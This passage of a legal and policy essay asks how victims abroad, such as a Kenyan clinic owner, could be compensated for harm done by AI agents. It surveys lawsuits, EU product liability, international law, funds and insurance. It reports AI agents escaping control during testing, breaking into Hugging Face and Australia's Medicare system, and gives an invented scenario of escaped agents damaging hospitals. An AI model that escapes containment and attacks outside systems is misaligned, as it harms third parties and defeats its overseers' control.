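On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. The state relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

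California is asking a court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost through the company's practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky conduct.

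The clinic owner would probably get none of this money, even if OpenAI were the company that had harmed her. Under the unfair practices law, judges can make a company return what it obtained from people unfairly. That could help OpenAI's customers if it misled them about safety, but she never paid it anything. The penalties go to public funds. In nuisance cases, judges can make defendants pay to remove a danger. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to deal with lead paint in Californian homes. But California brings such claims for its own residents and is unlikely to spend the proceeds in Kisumu.

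She could still benefit indirectly from the suit. An order to contain the agents properly would protect people in every country. The suit may also reveal details of the 80 incidents that might help victims who never received an email, or deleted it, recognise their own case. The complaint already mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. The objection is fair, but the reply could hurt OpenAI in a private suit, where a claimant has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Four American campaign groups have sued a wider set of companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. It lists a false report to the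 Philadelphia police alongside the Australian breach, and seeks a court order but no damages.

### Living in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

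| | Negligence in California | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Anyone, including companies | Individuals only |
| Losses covered | Injury and property damage; lost income alone only rarely | Death and injury; damage to property, unless used only for work; loss of data, unless used for work at all |
| Access to evidence | Broad exchange of documents before trial | A judge can order disclosure once the claim is plausible |
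| Models still in testing | Covered | Not covered |
| Time limit | Usually two or three years | Three years from knowing; also 10 years from sale, or 25 for slow injuries |

The most useful part of the directive deals with proof. If a company doesn't disclose evidence that a judge has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely. The court then presumes that the defect or link exists unless the company proves otherwise. The French presumption under the 1 mSv rule worked similarly.

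The directive also solves the jurisdiction problem for people in the EU. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, victims can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. Component makers are liable too, which may include the developer of a model that another firm built into a medical chatbot. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A court would have to decide whether that exemption covers a company such as Meta, which gives models away for commercial reasons.

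The clinic owner would gain little from the directive even if she lived in Lisbon, because her losses are business losses and the company had never put the agent on the market. For the same reasons, the directive would not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. It suits people injured by a finished product. It doesn't help Kenyans much either, since European courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage happened.

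A second proposal would have come closer to her case. In 2022 the European Commission drafted an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals, for any kind of loss that national law recognises. If a developer had breached a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that companies already faced the EU's AI Act and the new product rules. That is true, but it doesn't help a bystander whom neither covers.

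### Asking a government to claim

Kenya could take up the clinic owner's claim against the United States, but under the usual rule only after she has tried the American courts and failed. Australia could bring its own claim without waiting, because the agent broke into the government's own website.

Australia's announced response has focused on its own laws. AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and set up a task force in the country. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes possible police action and AI laws from 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One is to consider requiring companies to report AI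 incidents by a deadline. Another sets out options for making it an offence to fail to prevent them, which would avoid the problem that nobody at OpenAI meant to hack Medicare. A claim for compensation would have been small, because the agent read some files and settings but apparently destroyed nothing.

To claim against the United States, either government would need a rule that holds a state responsible for harm caused by a private company. International law has one, usually called the no-harm rule. Its best precedent is a case about a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the American border in the 1920s and 1930s. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid, although a private company ran the smelter. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence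 of the injury.

The rule requires only due diligence, so a state isn't liable for every injury. How much care is reasonable depends on what the state knew and could have done. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships in its waters, because Albania must have known about them. In early 2026 the US government could have said that it had no reason to expect an AI agent to attack foreign computers, but that would be harder to say after the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents.

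Even so, a claim today would probably fail. Governments disagree about whether the rule applies to computer networks. In UN negotiations they have accepted only a voluntary norm against knowingly allowing such attacks from their territory, and Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a binding rule. The United States could also point to California's lawsuit as evidence of diligence, since international law treats a state government's acts as the country's own.

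### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so may be breaking international law and may owe compensation.

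The court said a claimant must show first that climate change caused the damage, and then how much of the damage a particular state is responsible for. The judges accepted that this is harder than with local pollution, but not impossible. They also treated breach separately from compensation, so a state can be found to have broken the law before anyone has proved a loss. Where the extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may sometimes award a single overall sum. The same court did this in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million for wartime damage, a small fraction of the amount claimed.

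This reasoning would have helped the Marshallese, who could not identify which cancers the tests had caused. It would also help a country that had lost its call centres to AI from many companies in several states. It matters much less for the clinic owner, because one company's agent did the damage and the logs can prove it.

The opinion is about the environment, so a court would have to extend it to AI by analogy. It is also not binding. No state could bring such a case against the United States or China, the main developer states, without that country's consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority in the 1980s, and China doesn't accept it. Britain accepts it, and Google does much of its AI research there, but Britain excludes disputes with Commonwealth members, including Kenya. The General Assembly could ask the court for an opinion on AI, as it did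 on climate.

### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They also cite the right to life in human rights treaties, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but few put the risk at zero, so on this view states have to act now.

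The climate opinion, issued after Druzin and colleagues wrote, supports one of their points, that governments must take care over what private companies do. The first step of their argument, which relies on the precautionary principle, is weaker. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and many lawyers doubt that it binds states outside particular treaties. Precaution may also be a reason not to delay AI, since delaying AI that could cure diseases also leads to deaths.

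People abroad face a different difficulty when they rely on the right to life. The UN committee that monitors the main civil rights treaty says states must regulate companies whose activities foreseeably threaten lives in other countries. But the United States has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory, and China has signed but never ratified it.

Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, their argument would help the clinic owner little. It concerns threats to life on a vast scale, whereas she has lost $15,000. A government that broke the duty would have to start regulating, but would owe compensation only to people who could show that its failure caused their loss.

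## Designing compensation for cross-border AI harm

Under current law, the clinic owner in Kisumu would be unlikely to recover her $15,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sorts the alternatives into three approaches. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "net" pays victims regardless of fault, and the "carrot" gives companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure. The carrot might prevent some accidents, but a victim abroad would lose her claim and get nothing in return, whereas the Marshallese received some compensation when they lost theirs.

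### What the proposals offer a victim abroad

Tran is unusual in starting from the foreign victim. Tran thinks a workable system would combine strict liability, a pooled compensation fund, channelling and risk-sharing between states. One of Tran's models is the no-fault scheme attached to COVAX, the programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries. People with serious side effects could claim compensation without proving carelessness, even in countries at war or without working courts. Those who accepted a payment gave up the right to sue. This also benefited the manufacturers, because lawsuits in dozens of countries could have slowed supply.

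Tran chooses not to design an institution because the political obstacles to a binding agreement are so large. The clinic owner would therefore know the principles on which somebody ought to pay her, but not where to apply for compensation.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a plan based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for reactor accidents. An AI developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, whose liability would be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance. A break-in by an escaped AI agent might qualify even if it did only $15,000 of damage, because the agent could have gone on to cause a catastrophe. Trout doesn't mention victims in other countries. The Price-Anderson Act covers people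 whom an American reactor injures abroad, and a law based on Trout's plan would need a similar clause.

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a model bill for US states in July 2026. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, frontier developers would be strictly liable, without any cap, once the harm reaches one of these levels:

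- 100 deaths, or 500 people with serious injuries or illness, from one event or within twelve months
- $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

If several developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover shares from the others.

As worded, the bill applies if the harm happens in the state or if the model was available there. Since most leading models are available in California, a Kenyan could arguably sue under a Californian version. But the bill never mentions foreigners, and American courts often presume that a state's law stops at its borders. The bill also takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an American statute about systems vital to the United States, so an attack that shut down Kenya's power grid would probably have to qualify through deaths, injuries or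 property damage. The clinic owner could use the bill only if her loss was part of a much larger disaster.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), the idea works as follows:

1. Investors buy a bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them yearly interest of perhaps 10 to 14 per cent. This assumes a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing the money, plus a premium of four to six times that for taking an uncertain risk.
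3. If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back.

Five large developers paying about $10 million a year each could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event or total losses across the industry. A measurable event would release money fastest, but somebody would still have to divide it among the victims. The proposal has no rule for dividing the money and doesn't mention victims abroad.

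Treaty proposals offer victims even less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, which deal with limits on computing power, audits and inspections. Neither the review nor the treaty it recommends includes compensation. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of superintelligence. The treaty's council can respond to a violation with extra monitoring, confiscation of hardware, sanctions or a recommendation of "protective actions", which may include military force, but the listed responses do not include paying the people harmed.

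Governments have already signed one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. It calls for members to provide remedies for human rights violations, but it creates no fund and lets them exempt national security. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* notes that the treaty sets no particular sanctions for governments that don't comply.

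The treaty drafters are trying to prevent a disaster that would leave no survivors to compensate. The break-ins of 2026 were much smaller, and a treaty that only aims to prevent harm provides no compensation to people it fails to protect. The nuclear test treaties left the same gap. Governments banned atmospheric tests in 1963 without providing for people already exposed.

People designing liability rules for AI mostly study nuclear reactors rather than nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) justifies this by arguing that weapons involve centralised control and single, distinct disasters, whereas AI does not. Reactors are the better guide to insurance, but weapons tests better show what can go wrong with a foreigner's claim when nobody agreed on liability beforehand.

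### Who keeps the logs and who judges

The testing state held the measurements, which weakened almost every nuclear claim. The problem may be worse with AI, because a deleted log leaves nothing to examine, while Australian scientists could still measure traces of fallout in the soil at Maralinga decades later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had records of old test and training runs to search.

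*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the model bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have the evidence. Under strict liability, a victim would still have to show that a particular model caused the damage, and the bill contains no duty to keep or disclose logs.

A law could require developers to keep their agents' logs for, say, ten years. Developers could store the logs themselves and deposit only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. This would avoid creating a central archive of users' private data and trade secrets, which would be a tempting target for hackers. An independent body could then use the fingerprint to check whether a log was genuine. If the log was missing, the body could presume that the claimant was right, as the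 new EU product rules do when a company withholds evidence. These rules would not help when a criminal runs an open model on a private computer, because the developer has no log.

A claims body's power to collect payment matters as much as the evidence. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal could award compensation but could not make the United States pay it. Congress could pay, but it was judging a claim against its own government. A claims body for AI harm would need a fund set up in advance or the power to charge developers.

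The reactor treaties give cases to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That rule is hard to apply when a Californian company's agent runs in a data centre in Iowa and damages a computer in Kisumu. The oil rules work better because they use the courts of the country that suffered the damage. Other countries would then have to enforce the judgments, and *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay by the law professor Weil, suggests treaties that would oblige them to. Developers could reasonably fear bias in a victim's home courts, so a panel with members from both countries and a neutral chair might be easier for them to accept. The space convention provides for such a panel, but the awards of a panel for AI harm would need to be binding.

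### What to presume

The nuclear schemes' presumption of causation doesn't transfer directly, because the victim of an AI-assisted hack often can't tell which model was used. A more useful rule would presume that AI was involved if the attack showed certain technical signs, and pay the victim from a pool to which all frontier developers contribute, so she would not need to identify the model. Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* argues for no-fault schemes on similar grounds, because even strict liability can leave victims without a defendant when systems are opaque and many companies share in building them.

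A presumption of causation could be far more accurate for hacking than it was for cancer. If AI caused the whole rise in Japanese breaches last October, a fund that paid every victim would be compensating harm caused by AI in seven cases out of eight. At France's 1 mSv threshold, radiation would be the cause in about one cancer case in 2,000. The fund could also pay seven-eighths of each loss, so that total payments matched the harm caused by AI.

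Fraud would be a bigger problem than it was for the nuclear schemes. A claimant can't easily fake a tumour, but a company with poor security could blame AI for a breach it would have suffered anyway. The claims body would need technical staff to examine each attack, which would make small claims expensive to handle.

### Caps and reopening

Trout wants a cap on developers' liability because insurers will not sell unlimited cover at an affordable price. Trout also thinks that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Weil replies that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant solely to compensate people. If it is also meant to prevent disasters, he argues, developers should face the whole risk, including harm too large for them ever to pay for.

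Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. This works only if such near misses are common. With 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, a developer could in effect pay for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable one, but with ten it could pay for one only ten times larger. In a companion paper, Trout objects that courts would have to guess the size of a disaster that never happened, and that such awards might be unconstitutional. Punitive damages also go largely to whoever manages to sue. If a court in California dismissed the clinic owner's case, another claimant could collect damages meant to reflect the danger to the clinic owner as well.

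The nuclear record supports separating a limit on what a company owes from a limit on what victims receive. The United States has not capped the number of RECA claims or their total cost, but the Marshallese had to share a fixed sum. A legislature can cap a developer's liability to keep it insurable and still promise victims more money from another source. If it caps both, victims bear any losses above the limit.

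Settlements also need a reopening clause that works better than the Marshallese one did. It could apply when verified losses exceed a set figure, say 150 per cent of the original estimate, and an outside panel could make the decision instead of the payer's legislature. The clause would matter more for stolen data, which criminals can use for years, and for slow economic damage than for a break-in whose costs are clear within months. Payers want finality, as Elena Kagan argued about the Marshallese settlement, so they would probably offer less at first if a settlement included such a clause.

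The Future of Life Institute's bill overrides terms of service that limit liability or send disputes to arbitration. But a national government could still settle its citizens' claims for them, as the Marshallese government did in the Section 177 Agreement. A state law banning waivers would not have stopped that agreement, because federal treaties override state law in the United States.

### Who pays in, and when

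The Paris Convention's €1.5 billion for a reactor accident comes first from the operator's cover, then from its government (€500 million) and finally from all the member states together (€300 million). In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran suggests that AI could use similar layers but doubts whether the public should pay for private risks. Vaccines and electricity benefit nearly everyone, whereas AI companies keep much of the profit from their work. The case for public money is stronger when a government helped to create the risk. Tran's example is the regulatory sandbox, in which officials let companies test new technology under temporary exemptions from the law. The sandbox is also the closest parallel to a weapons test, because the state approves the experiment.

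A fund that gets all its money at the start can run out, as the Marshallese one did, and a voluntary fund may never start. The oil and reactor pools avoid both problems by billing a whole industry after an accident. This might work less well for AI. AI Frontiers warns that a disaster big enough to trigger a bond would probably also cause AI shares to fall. A levy on developers would therefore come due when they could least afford it, so a fund should collect much of its money before any disaster.

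*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes one way to collect the money. The government would insure developers against the largest disasters and charge a fee for each big training run. Trout would spend the fees on safety research and doesn't explain how victims would get paid. A government could divide the money between research and a victims' reserve, and set aside part of that reserve for people abroad. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation already sets aside half of its fund for victims abroad.

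### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that an American developer's AI agents escape during a test and damage hospitals and banks in two countries. Country A loses $2 billion and Country B, which is poorer, loses $1 billion. Over the next five years criminals exploit data that the agents left exposed, and the losses double to $4 billion and $2 billion. The developer is insured for $500 million and could pay another $1 billion before going bankrupt. These numbers are invented.

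**Lawsuits.** Victims from Country A sue together in California, and after five years the company has paid out $1.5 billion, of which the lawyers took a third. The judge tells victims from Country B to sue at home, and by the time they win there, the company has no money left.

**A capped settlement with a waiver.** In the first year the two governments accept $1 billion and give up all claims, including future ones. They divide the money in proportion to their losses.

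**A tiered fund.** The insurer pays $500 million. Ten other developers each pay $50 million a year for five years, or $2.5 billion in total. The governments of the developer states add $1 billion, which brings the fund to $4 billion, and advance cash until the developers' payments come in. The fund's managers don't know how far claims will rise, so they first pay half of each loss, as the *Erika* fund did. When losses reach $6 billion, they have enough to raise everyone to two-thirds. If they had paid the first $3 billion of losses in full, only $1 billion would have remained for the next $3 billion.

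| | Country A receives | Country B receives | Share of the final $6 billion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | $1 billion | Nothing | 17% | Year five |
| Settlement with waiver | $667 million | $333 million | 17% | Year one |
| Tiered fund | $2.67 billion | $1.33 billion | 67% | Half of known losses early, the rest over five years |

The settlement pays as much overall as the lawsuits, does so four years earlier, and is much better for Country B. A government with poor access to American courts could sensibly accept such a settlement. But accepting one without a reopening clause would be a mistake, because the payment covers a third of the losses known at the time and only a sixth of the final losses.

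The fund pays four times as much as the settlement, mainly because the example puts four times as much money into it. If it held only the insurance and a $500 million catastrophe bond, it would pay $1 billion, the same as the settlement. The tiered structure does treat the two countries equally, as well as early and late victims.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, these victims would not have to prove negligence, and they would have six years from discovering a loss to sue. They could also sue any other developer that helped build the model. If no other developer had helped, strict liability would not have added to the $1.5 billion.

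### Whether a fund would make developers careless

The moral hazard objection is that the responsible company in the example pays only its insurance premiums, while its competitors pay $2.5 billion. Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits a company's liability to what it owns, and that a cap set well above that amount, with compulsory insurance, would make the company more careful than it is now. But the example's $500 million limit is far below the $1.5 billion available, so it does not meet this condition. Making the company pay its other $1 billion first would raise compensation to 83 per cent of the losses, though it would probably put the company out of business.

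Trout also expects insurers to act as inspectors. Reactor insurers send engineers to check plants, and the American reactor owners' safety institute once forced out a utility's chief executive by sharing its ignored warnings with the board and the regulator. Reactors change slowly, however, while AI companies release new models every few months. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers struggle with harms that are diffuse, slow or unclear in cause. Such harms are common in cross-border cases.

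Charging companies more when they pose more risk would also help. American reactor owners paid a fixed fee per unit of power for government coverage, so once they had chosen a reactor's size, the fee gave them no reason to be more careful. The AI Frontiers proposal would raise the interest a developer pays if independent auditors rated its safety poorly. Trout would ask experts and developers to estimate the risk and reward answers that prove more common than the group predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. Developers would still have a reason to understate risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answer when setting its fee.

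A government that backs a fund can attach conditions to its support. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists security requirements, disclosure and contributions to the cost. A developer state would naturally choose conditions that protect its own residents. Other governments would have to insist, before an accident happens, that foreign victims can claim on equal terms.

### The cost to innovation

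Weil thinks that full liability would slow AI only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. This assumes that developers collect most of the benefits, but Trout points out that some go to people who don't pay for them. A company that bore all the costs of AI but received only part of its value would build too little of it. How much this matters depends on how much companies have to pay. In the example, each contributor pays $50 million a year, and AI Frontiers reports that leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A levy of that size would probably not delay a new model.

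People disagree about how liability rules affected nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the Price-Anderson Act "successfully nurtured" the industry by giving insurers and utilities confidence. Weil writes that capped liability combined with strict safety rules almost entirely stifled it. American utilities ordered most of their reactors before the late 1970s and very few afterwards, so each view fits one period. Safety rules and construction costs also changed in those years, and demand fell, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the liability rules.

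Liability is harder to design for open models, which anybody can download. The Future of Life Institute would make their developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Some developers might then stop releasing open models, which engineers in poorer countries depend on to build their own products. The rule could protect people abroad from disaster and leave criminals with fewer models to misuse, but it could also leave people abroad with fewer useful tools.

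### Rival developer states

Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make a global agreement on liability very difficult. Each would worry that the other was hiding accidents, and neither would want to burden its own companies alone. An agreement without them could have the same problem as the nuclear ban treaty, whose members have duties to victims but little money because the states that caused the harm stayed out.

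A smaller group of countries could still start. The reactor treaties began without the Soviet Union, though this left Chernobyl's neighbours with nobody to claim compensation from after the accident. Unlike the states that tested nuclear weapons, AI companies want foreign customers, so the European Union could make insurance and a contribution to a victims' fund conditions of selling AI there. The fund could also compensate residents harmed by models from outside the group and try to recover the money later. Kiribati could not impose such conditions alone, but it could join a group that did. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade one of the more promising ways to get countries to sign an AI treaty.

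Weil acknowledges that strict rules could drive developers to countries with weaker ones. Developers would still be liable for harm in the countries they had left, but a judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets there. Developers would find it harder to give up access to a large market than to move an office.

### Losses nobody can insure

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out tests for whether a risk is insurable, including whether losses happen by chance, whether their size is limited and whether customers can afford the premium. Chatbot errors can pass these tests, but a disaster that hits thousands of companies at once may not, because insurers have no past cases to base a price on and the losses could exceed their capital.

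In those cases private insurance can supply only the first layer of compensation, and victims depend on levies and governments for the rest. Trout estimates that a useful cap would be $200 billion, which is 400 times the largest bond the market could support at first, according to AI Frontiers. Even the $3 billion to $5 billion that AI Frontiers hopes for within some years would cover only a small part of such a loss. A government that promised to cover the remainder would take on a very large liability to foreigners, and the history of compensation for nuclear testing gives little reason to expect governments to volunteer.

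A country that lost its call centres to AI would have no accident to insure against and no single company to charge. The closest precedent is climate change. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they recognised the damage that warming does to poorer countries but ruled out liability and compensation for it. They did not set up a fund for that damage until 2022, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the field as significantly underfunded. Under such a fund, poor countries don't have to prove who caused the damage, but donors decide how much to give. A levy on AI companies' worldwide sales would provide steadier money, if the companies' home countries allowed other governments to collect it.
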